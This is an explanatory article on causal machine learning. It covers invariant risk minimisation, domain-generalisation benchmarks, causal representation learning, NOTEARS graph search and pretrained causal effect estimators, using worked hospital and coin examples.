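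The method of Peters and colleagues, invariant causal prediction, tests every set of variables like this and returns only the variables that all the surviving sets have in common. The direct causes should form one of the surviving sets, so whatever the method returns is very probably a real cause. The price of this caution is that it may return nothing. In the example, the overall recovery rate is 0.65 in both hospitals, so the *empty* set of variables also passes, and it has nothing in common with any other set. Suppose a third hospital also tosses a coin, but 70% of its patients are severe cases. Its overall rate is 0.57, which eliminates the empty set, and the method then correctly returns severity and treatment. With real data the answer is often empty, as Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) note in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*

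The second hospital's records also settle a question that the first hospital's left open. In the alternative story, where the first hospital assigned treatment by coin toss and "severe" meant a later complication, the second hospital's treated patients would also recover at a rate of 0.58, not 0.70. Settling the question this way is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because a different way of assigning treatment is an intervention, even if nobody meant it as an experiment. For this, we have to assume that recovery works the same way in both hospitals.

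### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing every set of variables soon becomes impractical, since 20 variables form more than a million sets. It also makes little sense for photographs, where the variables are pixels but the causal relations are between the objects shown. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) therefore let a network learn its own features. In one example, a classifier must tell cows from camels. Cows might stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. Grass is a good clue in both countries but less reliable in one than in the other, which suggests that it is a shortcut. Developers usually shuffle their pictures together before training, which discards this information.

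A small model shows the same thing in numbers. X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of it:

X₁ := N₁, Y := X₁ + N₂, X₂ := Y + N₃

The noise terms N₁ and N₂ have variance v, which differs between environments, and N₃ has variance 1. The most accurate linear prediction of Y is (X₁ + vX₂)/(v + 1). Its weight on X₂, the effect of Y, is 0.91 if v is 10 and 0.95 if v is 20. The rule "Y equals X₁" is less accurate in both environments, but its weight on X₁ never changes, and it still works if somebody sets X₂ to a million. Invariant causal prediction would reject even this rule, because the rule's errors have a larger variance in the second environment.

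Ordinary training minimises the average error on all the data together. Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, splits the network into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. If Rₑ is the average error in environment e, the aim is to

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), such that w is the best classifier for Φ in every training environment e

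This is too hard to compute directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty. They let Φ produce the final score and multiply it by a number w, which stays at 1:

minimise Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ(dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw)²], with the derivative at w = 1

The derivative is zero if no slight rescaling of the score would reduce the error in that environment. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

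### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tried this on pictures of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so someone who read every digit correctly would get only 75% of the labels right. They then coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% at test.

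| Method | Accuracy in training (%) | Accuracy at test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on digits without colour | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75 | 75 |

The penalty discourages the use of colour because no single prediction based on colour is right in both environments. Suppose a network uses only colour and gives every red digit an 85% chance of having label 1. This is right on average, but too high for the first environment and too low for the second. Networks usually express such chances as log-odds, here ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.73. Multiplying this score by 0.8 would reduce the error in the first environment, and multiplying it by 1.27 would reduce it in the second, so the penalty is positive in both. A network that uses shape can give its predicted label a 75% chance, which is right in both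 environments and incurs no penalty.

IRM's accuracy came within about six points of that of the network trained on images without colour. But anyone choosing a method by its accuracy in the training environments would have picked ordinary training and set λ to zero.

### Two shortcuts and two environments

The coloured digits have only one shortcut. Suppose each picture also has a border that is black or white. Colour matches the label in 80% of cases in the first environment and 90% in the second, while the border matches it in 90% and then 80%, independently of colour. A network could simply count how many of the two clues point to label 1. If both do, the chance that the label is 1 is

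(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.97

in both environments. If only one does, the chance is 0.5 in both. The count is therefore perfectly invariant across the training data, and it predicts 85% of the labels correctly, against 75% for shape. IRM would have no reason to discard it. Yet if both clues matched the label in only 10% of cases at test, the count would be right only 10% of the time. A third training environment where both clues match in 70% of cases would expose the problem, because the 0.97 would drop to 0.84.

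Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM can fail to find the right features if there are too few environments. According to the summary by Cheng et al. (2026) in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, the conditions depend on the number of environments and the number of dimensions of the spurious features.

Arjovsky and colleagues' own guarantee for linear models requires roughly d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments, where d is the number of inputs and r the number of independent features that the representation keeps. With 20 inputs and 10 features, that is 12 environments. Some problems need fewer. In their simulations with 20 inputs, three environments were enough for IRM to estimate the causal weights better than its rivals. The penalty can also be a poor substitute for the original condition.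 *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports failures on variants of the coloured digits, most clearly where colour is the stable feature instead of shape.

### Ordinary training, carefully tuned

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), two of the four people who proposed IRM, soon compared it with ordinary training on a large scale in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They used seven image collections, each divided into several domains, or environments. One collection, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of things. The researchers trained networks on all the domains but one and tested them on the one left out. For each such test, they tried nine methods, including IRM and ordinary training, with 20 random choices of settings per method. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

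Ordinary training did as well as the special methods. On PACS it reached 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best published result listed in the study. That comparison is a little unfair because most earlier work had used smaller networks, but the nine methods in the study were tested under the same conditions.

One reason is that nobody can tune λ on a domain they haven't seen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete if it has no rule for choosing its settings. Some earlier researchers did not report how they chose their settings, so they may have used the test data.

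The kind of problem also matters. In all the collections except the coloured digits, the domain changes how the pictures look but probably not which label fits a given picture. For example, a sketch of a dog is still labelled "dog". Arjovsky and colleagues had already suggested that ordinary training should do well when people assign the labels by looking at the input.

### Causal features against all features

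In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the underlying idea more directly, on tables whose columns have meaningful names. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and used published research to sort the features. For diabetes, they counted four of the 25 features as causal: sex, education, former smoking and marital status. A wider group of 17 "arguably causal" features also included ones such as obesity and diet, which may affect diabetes but may also be affected by it. The remaining features included high blood pressure, which diabetes can cause.

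They trained many kinds of models on each group of features and tested them in new domains. In all 16 tasks, models trained on all the features were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both familiar and new domains. Using only the causal features did not reduce the drop in accuracy from familiar to new domains, and in seven tasks that drop was significantly smaller with all the features.

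Some of the causal models had very few features to learn from. Only five of 7,491 features counted as causal for predicting deaths in hospital, and in seven tasks the causal models mostly predicted the more common outcome for everyone. But the wider group of features didn't beat the full set either. In all five tasks that had features the target affects, adding these to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains.

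In the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could test them, IRM and four related methods never outperformed standard models that used the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned any features as causes in only one of six tasks. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random sets of features per task. Some of these sets outperformed the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, and all of those sets left out the skill that the question tested. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer, so this exception doesn't support the case for causal features.

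### Why the theory can still be right

Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theorems, but they question whether the assumptions are realistic. The theorems guarantee that if interventions may change the features by any amount, no other predictor has a smaller maximum error than the causal one. After a mild change, another predictor may do better. With the coloured digits, colour predicts the label better than shape does as long as it matches the label in more than 75% of cases. If the match fell from 85% to 80%, the distribution would have shifted, but a network that relied on colour would still be more accurate than one that relied on shape.

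Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, compare two models in a simulation with one causal feature and several others. The model that uses all the features predicts better if the other features keep their relation to the outcome, but the model that uses only the causal feature predicts better if that relation changes sign. Salaudeen et al. (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, argue that a benchmark tests causal methods properly only if the spurious correlations reverse or become weak enough in the new domain. These results are compatible with Richens and Everitt's theorem because the theorem concerns agents that cope with a very wide range of interventions.

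The guarantee also requires the inputs to include every direct cause. If the two hospitals did not record severity, a model that predicted recovery from treatment alone at one hospital would not carry over to the other, even though treatment is a real cause of recovery.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, think that hidden confounders like this explain Nastl and Hardt's results. They prove that features which carry information about the confounder can help, even if they cause nothing. Suppose 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones arrive by ambulance, which has no effect on their recovery. Among treated patients who came by ambulance, the recovery rates in the two hospitals are 0.51 and 0.54. The gap between the hospitals is 0.03 for these patients and 0.08 for the other treated patients, compared with 0.12 for all treated patients, so including ambulance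 arrival as a feature makes the prediction more stable.

Their evidence that this happens in the real datasets is less convincing. They estimate the concept shift at about 2 for seven of the eight datasets they examined, but their measure cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome, so something must be wrong with the estimates. Machlanski and colleagues offer simpler evidence. In three tasks where the causal models had done especially badly, they found that many of the supposedly causal features, such as place of birth and race when predicting income, had the least stable relation to the outcome. Many non-causal features were stable. Nastl and Hardt may have misclassified some features, or hidden confounders may be responsible. The mechanism itself can also differ between places. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California.

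Finally, a target's effects can be better evidence about it than its causes. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) gives an example in which a rule based on the target's direct causes is wrong 20% of the time in every domain, while a rule based only on one of its effects is almost always right, because the mechanism that produces this effect never changes. Doctors use effects in this way when they diagnose a disease from its symptoms and not just its risk factors. But an effect can become unreliable evidence when its mechanism changes. In the same example, a rule that uses such an effect is wrong 1% and 4% of the time in the training domains and 49% of the time in a new one.

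### When it should help

Newer methods have not reversed the general result. Jalaldoust (2026), in *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, still finds no consistent improvement over ordinary training on the standard benchmarks, and attributes this partly to methods assuming the wrong structure. But recent work has made it clearer when to expect a benefit.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, added shortcuts to book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. A shortcut could depend on the label, share a hidden cause with it, or correlate with it because of how the researchers selected the texts. The correlation differed in strength between the two training environments and reversed in the test data. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) beat ordinary training by 7 to 58 percentage points in all nine combinations of text and shortcut type, but scored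 2 to 12 points lower than ordinary training on data resembling the training set.

It also worked on a correlation that researchers had not added to the data themselves. The task was to identify which of two professions a person had from a short biography. The person's gender matched the stereotype for their profession in 99% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other and 0% in the test set. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43% to 79%.

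These conditions were favourable because the researchers arranged the environments to expose the shortcut and then tested with the shortcut completely reversed. They also trained only the last layer of a small language model. They cite an earlier study of IRM that found little benefit when the environments were different genres of text. In another of their tests, the names of two actors partly predicted whether a film review was positive. IRM raised accuracy only from 73.9% to 74.5%, and a stronger penalty lowered it to 70.4%. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports a similar pattern on PACS, where moderate pressure towards invariance helped and too much removed useful information.

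Developers often have a few labelled examples from the new environment. Kostin and colleagues study what causal knowledge adds in that case. They train several candidate models on the old data, each restricted to features that might be stable, and use the new examples to choose among the models or combine them. For linear models with d inputs, learning from the new data alone takes on the order of d/ε examples to get within ε of the best possible error. In favourable cases, their method needs only on the order of d. With 20 inputs and ε = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, that is 20 examples instead of 2,000. They also prove that no procedure can reliably benefit from the candidates if their errors in the new environment are too similar. Large shifts tend to make those errors differ more, so causal knowledge is most useful when the shift is large.

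Training for invariance is therefore worth trying when the inputs contain something stable to rely on, the suspected shortcut varies between the training environments, and a large change is likely or would do serious harm. The second condition is easy to miss, even in the pneumonia case, which Nastl and Hardt suggest is promising for causal methods. If every hospital in the training data had given asthma patients the same extra care, the asthma rule would have held in every environment, and IRM would have kept it. To detect the problem, the researchers would have needed records from a hospital with a different practice, or a doctor who knew why those patients survived.

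## Learning causal variables, graphs and effects

Training for invariance can make one prediction more dependable, but it doesn't produce a causal model. Other researchers want networks to recover parts of such a model. Some try to find the variables in data that are only pixels, and others the causal links between variables they already know. A third group skips both steps and estimates the effect of a treatment directly from a table of records.

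### Finding the variables behind the pixels

The hospital's records have columns for severity, treatment and recovery, but a photograph is made of pixels and has no separate variables for the objects it shows. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of a finger that moves and makes a cube fall. In a causal model of the scene, only the positions of the finger and the cube change, but in the picture many pixels change at once, and every pixel may change if the camera or the lighting moves as well.

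Causal representation learning tries to work back from such data to the variables that have causes and effects. It assumes that each picture X comes from a few unknown variables through some unknown function G:

X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ)

In one design, an encoder network compresses a picture into a few numbers that stand for the noise terms of a structural causal model. The model's equations turn these numbers into causal variables, and a decoder network rebuilds the picture from those variables. Training makes the rebuilt picture match the original.

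Even a perfect match doesn't show that the network has found the right variables. Suppose every picture depends on two independent quantities, S₁ and S₂, which follow the same bell curve around zero. Now define

T₁ = (S₁ + S₂)/√2 and T₂ = (S₁ − S₂)/√2

T₁ and T₂ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Anyone who knows them can calculate S₁ and S₂, and therefore the picture. So a network that encodes T₁ and T₂ can rebuild every picture just as accurately as one that encodes S₁ and S₂. Infinitely many other mixtures would work equally well, and more pictures would not narrow them down.

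Interventions can distinguish S₁ and S₂ from T₁ and T₂. Let S₁ be the brightness of a lamp and S₂ the position of a door. If somebody turns up the lamp, S₁ changes and S₂ does not, but T₁ and T₂ both change. A learner that prefers the description in which the fewest variables change would choose the lamp and the door. This preference assumes that small changes to a system tend to alter only a few of its causal mechanisms, which Schölkopf and colleagues call the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. The method would fail if people always changed the lamp and the door together, because it can separate only variables that the interventions change separately.

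A second view of the scene can also help. A light meter next to the lamp measures its brightness but not the position of the door, so the information shared by the meter and the picture must be the brightness.

### A tunnel with known causes

Researchers usually test these methods on data they have simulated to fit their own assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, instead used a real device, a tunnel with red, green and blue lights at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotating polarising filters in between. They controlled all five settings (three brightnesses and two angles) that determine each picture, apart from noise. A network trained with the correct settings as labels can infer them from the pictures, so the pictures contain the necessary information.

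Gamella and colleagues tried three methods that do not get these labels. One, a contrastive method by Buchholz and colleagues, needs data with interventions on each variable in turn. Given 60,000 pictures, it scored 0.29 for recovering the settings, where 1 is perfect. On pictures from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel, it scored 0.89. The method assumes that the same settings always give exactly the same picture, but the real lights flicker and the sensors add noise. They conclude that the method is highly sensitive to such noise.

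A multiview method by Yao and colleagues, which compared the camera with other sensors, recovered the colours but not the angles of the filters. This is surprising because two of the sensors measured those angles almost directly, and the researchers had specified which settings the views shared. The part of the network that processed the pictures had failed to pick up the angles.

The last method, CITRIS, learns from sequences and requires a record of which variable was changed at each step. The variables it recovered accounted for only 9% of the variation in the matching settings on average, and 12% with the simulator, so noise can't be the main reason for its failure.

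Gamella and colleagues first reproduced experiments from the original papers, so a simple programming error is unlikely to explain the failures. They can't rule out that the multiview method or CITRIS would have succeeded with other network designs or more data. The test was also easier than the full problem because a program chose the settings according to a causal model that fitted each method's assumptions, and only the step from settings to measurements was realistic. A method that fails this test will probably fail on harder systems too, and may fail on them even if it passes.

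### Searching for a graph by gradient descent

If the variables are known, the remaining task is to find the arrows that show which variables affect which. Three variables allow 25 graphs without loops, but ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸, so trying every graph soon becomes impossible. *DAGs with NO TEARS* (Zheng, Aragam and colleagues, 2018) turned the search into a smooth optimisation problem, which a computer can solve by small adjustments, much as it trains a neural network.

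Their method, NOTEARS, keeps the strengths of all possible arrows in a table W, where Wᵢⱼ is the effect of variable i on variable j and zero means that there is no arrow. It adjusts the strengths to predict every variable as well as possible from the others, with a penalty that keeps the number of arrows small. Without a further condition, the result would be full of loops, since an effect usually helps to predict its cause. The condition is

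h(W) = tr(e^(W∘W)) − d = 0

where d is the number of variables, W∘W is the table with every entry squared, and tr adds up the entries on the diagonal. The exponential of a table A is the sum I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …, where I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The diagonal of Aᵏ collects every route of k arrows that returns to where it started. So h is a weighted total of all the loops in the graph, and it is zero exactly when there are none.

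With two variables, let a be the strength of the arrow from X to Y and b the strength of the arrow from Y to X. If a is 1, then h is about 1.09 when b is also 1, about 0.01 when b is 0.1, and zero when b is zero. Because h changes gradually, the method can start from a graph with loops and weaken them step by step.

### Arrows that depend on the units

NOTEARS and related methods did very well on simulated data. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) found that much of this success came from the way researchers simulate variables. Each variable is typically a sum of its causes plus noise, so variance tends to grow from cause to effect. A trivial method that sorted the variables by variance, then regressed each one on those before it, did about as well as the sophisticated methods. When Reisach and colleagues rescaled all the variables to the same variance, the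 sophisticated methods no longer recovered the graph.

A two-variable example shows why. Let X have variance 1, and let Y be X plus independent noise of variance 1, so that Y has variance 2. Apart from a penalty on arrows, NOTEARS scores a graph by the total variance it leaves unexplained, and lower is better. The graph X → Y leaves 1 for X and 1 for Y, for a total of 2. The graph Y → X leaves 2 for Y and 0.5 for X, for a total of 2.5, so the correct graph has the better score.

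Suppose these are lengths in metres, and X is then recorded in feet. The variance of X becomes 10.8. The correct graph leaves 10.8 + 1 = 11.8, and the wrong one leaves 2 + 5.4 = 7.4. Changing the units has reversed the inferred arrow, even though it can't change what causes what. If we rescale both variables to variance 1, both graphs leave 1.5.

If the noise is Gaussian, linear models fit equally well in both directions, so the two directions should tie. The unscaled score breaks the tie by assuming that the noise terms have equal variance in the data's units. That is reasonable when there is good reason to believe the assumption, but on the benchmarks it often held only because the researchers had programmed the data that way. Other assumptions can break the tie without depending on units. For instance, if Y is a nonlinear function of X plus independent noise, a model of the same form usually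 does not fit from Y to X.

### Which model adapts faster

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed another way to find the direction of an arrow. After an intervention on a system, a model with the correct arrow should only need to change the part the intervention affected, so it should adapt to the new data faster than a model with the arrow reversed. The learner doesn't need to know what the intervention was. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found that the correct model adapts faster after interventions on the cause, but not always after interventions on the effect.

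The two coins that agree in 90% of tosses show the difference. Suppose the forward model is correct, so that Y copies X. One intervention bends X so that 80% of its tosses come up 1. The other replaces Y with a separate coin that has the same bias.

| Number in the model | Before | After bending X | After replacing Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward: P(X=1) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Forward: P(Y=1) when X is 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
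| Forward: P(Y=1) when X is 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Backward: P(Y=1) | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Backward: P(X=1) when Y is 1 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Backward: P(X=1) when Y is 0 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

After somebody bends X, the forward model has to change one number and the backward model all three. But the speed of learning depends mainly on how far the numbers have to move, not on how many change. Networks usually adjust log-odds, so we can measure the distance as the sum of the squared changes in log-odds. After the bend, it is 1.9 for the forward model and 4.9 for the backward one. After somebody replaces Y, it is 13.5 for the forward model and 11.6 for the backward one, so the backward model has less to learn even though it is the wrong one.

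Le Priol and colleagues prove that if each variable has K possible values and the intervention is on the cause, the wrong model's distance is at least K times the correct model's. In their experiments with 20 values per variable, the correct model adapted faster after interventions on the cause. After interventions on the effect, the result depended on how they had generated the original probabilities. With one method the wrong model adapted faster, and with another neither had a clear advantage.

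With the first method, the correct model still adapted faster on average over equal numbers of both interventions. Adaptation speed can therefore be useful evidence if interventions on causes are common enough. But a learner that sees only one intervention and doesn't know which variable it altered can't tell whether the faster model is the right one. Both models fit the original tosses perfectly, so the evidence comes from the intervention.

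### Training on simulated causal models

A pretrained effect estimator does most of its learning before it receives any real data. It is a transformer that reads a whole table, with one row per patient for example, and outputs the estimated effects of a treatment. Nobody trains it on the new table. Its original training repeats four steps:

1. A program draws a random structural causal model.
2. The program generates a table of passive observations from that model.
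3. It intervenes in the model to get the correct answers, such as the outcomes of treated patients if nobody had treated them.
4. The network predicts these answers from the table, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the error.

The models have to be simulated because no real table shows what would have happened to the same patient with and without treatment.

In *Do-PFN*, Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on millions of simulated models, which took 48 hours on one graphics card. On more than 1,000 simulated datasets with various causal structures, it did about as well as methods that received the correct graph. These datasets closely resembled its training data, though, so the results mainly show that the network had learned its task.

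Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025), in *CausalPFN*, pretrained a network on simulated causal models and tested it on 310 versions of standard benchmarks, which combine real information about people with simulated outcomes. It had the best average rank of all the methods at estimating how effects differ between individuals, although several conventional methods beat it on one benchmark. The researchers also tested TabPFN, a similar network pretrained only to predict. After some extra training on the simulated causal models, its error in the average effect fell from 60% to 22% on one dataset, so the simulated interventions had evidently taught it something it hadn't learned from prediction.

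*Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) compares three such estimators on simulated earnings of workers in a job-training programme. CausalPFN's estimate of the average effect was off by 17% in one version of the data and 24% in the other. A conventional method, which fits one model to the treated workers and another to the untreated ones, was off by 28% and 4%. The conventional method needed half an hour of tuning, while CausalPFN took 18 seconds. Do-PFN and a third estimator, CausalFM, were off by about 90% in both versions because they shrank the effect towards zero.

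Cresswell also helped to develop CausalPFN, but its results here match the published ones, and the code is public. The benchmark's lack of hidden confounders matters more. CausalPFN assumes there are none, while Do-PFN doesn't, so CausalPFN had the advantage of a correct assumption.

### What the simulator assumes

To make a training example, CausalPFN's simulator takes a table, picks two columns and relabels them as the expected outcomes with and without treatment. It then assigns the treatment at random, with probabilities that depend only on the recorded features. The training data therefore contain no hidden confounders, and the network learns to attribute any remaining difference in outcome between similar treated and untreated people to the treatment.

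Given the invented hospital's records, including severity, an ideal version of this network would correctly estimate that treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.10. Without the severity column, it would estimate that treatment lowers the chance by 0.14, and more records would only reduce the uncertainty around that wrong estimate.

In the second hospital story, where "severe" means a later complication, the network would answer from the same table that the treatment helps, although it does harm. The adjustment formula would give the same wrong answer, but a statistician who uses it must first decide whether severity came before treatment. Someone who gives a table to a pretrained network may make that decision without noticing. According to Stith and colleagues, Ham and colleagues (2026) have proposed a way to filter out columns recorded after treatment. No filter could do this from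 the hospital's table alone, because the table is the same in both stories.

Do-PFN's simulator includes hidden confounders, so models with different effects can produce the same table, and the network's answer then depends on how often the simulator generates each model. *FADO* (2026) shows mathematically that, in a related method, the estimate tends towards the average of the models that the data can't distinguish, weighted by how common each was in the simulation.

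In the coin example, P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.9 in the forward model and 0.5 in the hidden-coin model. If these were the only models from the simulator that fit the tosses, and it produced them equally often, the network would output 0.7, which is wrong in both cases. If it produced the forward model nine times as often as the other, the output would be 0.86. More tosses would not change either estimate. Balazadeh and colleagues prove that, in general, such estimates converge to the true effect if and only if the effect is identifiable among the models the simulator can produce.

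A network can still be useful in such a case if it reports its uncertainty. Do-PFN outputs a distribution of outcomes, and Robertson and colleagues found that this distribution was suitably wide in tests with a hidden confounder. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that existing estimators cannot flag effects that the data do not determine.

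But the criticism has some merit when the outcome is yes or no. Do-PFN predicts the outcome itself, so for the coins it would give Y a 0.7 chance of being 1. It would give the same answer given good evidence that the chance was 0.7. Some newer estimators return a range for the effect instead. For the coins, the ideal range would be 0.45 to 0.95, if we allow for any hidden cause.

### When reality differs from the simulation

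Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that Do-PFN depends critically on how well its simulated models match real ones. Balazadeh and colleagues tested the effect of a mismatch by training versions of CausalPFN on one family of mathematical functions and evaluating them on another. The networks became severely overconfident. The researchers could correct this by comparing the predictions with observed outcomes and widening the error margins accordingly. But that comparison can't reveal a hidden confounder, because misleading rates like the hospital's fit the observed outcomes perfectly.

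In *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026) kept the people and true effects in each simulated world fixed and varied only which columns of data the estimators received. Some tests included the confounder, while others hid it but included something else that made the effect identifiable, such as an instrument, which is a source of random variation in the treatment that affects the outcome only through the treatment.

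An instrument would solve the hospital's problem of unrecorded severity. Suppose a coin toss decides which doctors get a reminder to prescribe, and the reminder raises the treatment rate from 0.40 to 0.60. If the recovery rate rises from 0.64 to 0.66, the effect of treatment is 0.02/0.20 = 0.10. This calculation doesn't use severity, but we must know that the reminder affects recovery only through the treatment.

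No pretrained estimator was best in every test, and some of their estimates changed when Jung and colleagues altered a simulated world without altering the causal effect. Jung and colleagues then tried a method that separates choosing what to estimate from estimating it. A person states each column's role, a standard formula specifies which averages to compare, and TabPFN estimates those averages. This method did about as well as the pretrained causal estimators and better than several of them, so the causal estimators' advantage may come largely from good prediction.

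Jung and colleagues also used real trials in which the true effect is known to be zero. One of these offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work. The bonus can't have changed what they earned before the offer, so any estimated effect on those earlier earnings is an error. The most accurate method varied between trials.

Recent estimators give users more ways to supply what they know. Stith and colleagues report large improvements when a network also receives partial information about which variables influence which, and describe another network that accepts a complete causal graph. *CIDER-FM* (2026) accepts both experimental and observational data. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) notes that existing estimators differ mainly in the causal structures their simulators assume.

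The same kind of training can teach a network to infer graphs instead of effects. *CDFM* (2026) describes a network trained only on simulated mechanisms. The network reportedly did well at recovering the light tunnel's graph from measured variables and at identifying which variable was the cause in 95 real cause-and-effect pairs. These results are encouraging evidence that the assumptions used in simulations can suit real systems. But Stith and colleagues also cite a test in which an earlier network of this type did poorly on causal structures missing from its training.

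### What people supply and what the methods learn

| Method | What people supply | What it learns from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive representation learning | An intervention on each variable; linear effects between the variables | The variables and their graph |
| Multiview representation learning | Several sensors that share some causes | The shared causes |
| CITRIS | Sequences, with the variable that somebody changed at each step | The variables |
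| NOTEARS | The variables; no loops or hidden causes; noise of similar size | The arrows and their strengths |
| Adaptation speed | The variables; data from before and after an intervention | The direction of an arrow |
| CausalPFN | A simulator without hidden confounders | The size of the effect |
| Do-PFN | A simulator with many causal structures | Outcomes under intervention, averaged over the models that fit |

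None of these methods gets its causal information from observational data alone, as we would expect from the causal hierarchy theorem. They still learn a lot that people would find hard to specify, such as how a treatment's benefit varies with dozens of features.

They also differ in how easily a user can check their assumptions. A doctor who sees an arrow from severity to treatment can object that the complication came after the treatment, but nobody can inspect millions of simulated models this way. Before relying on a pretrained estimator, a hospital would need to know at least whether the simulator used to train it allowed for hidden causes, and whether every column in the table dates from before the treatment.
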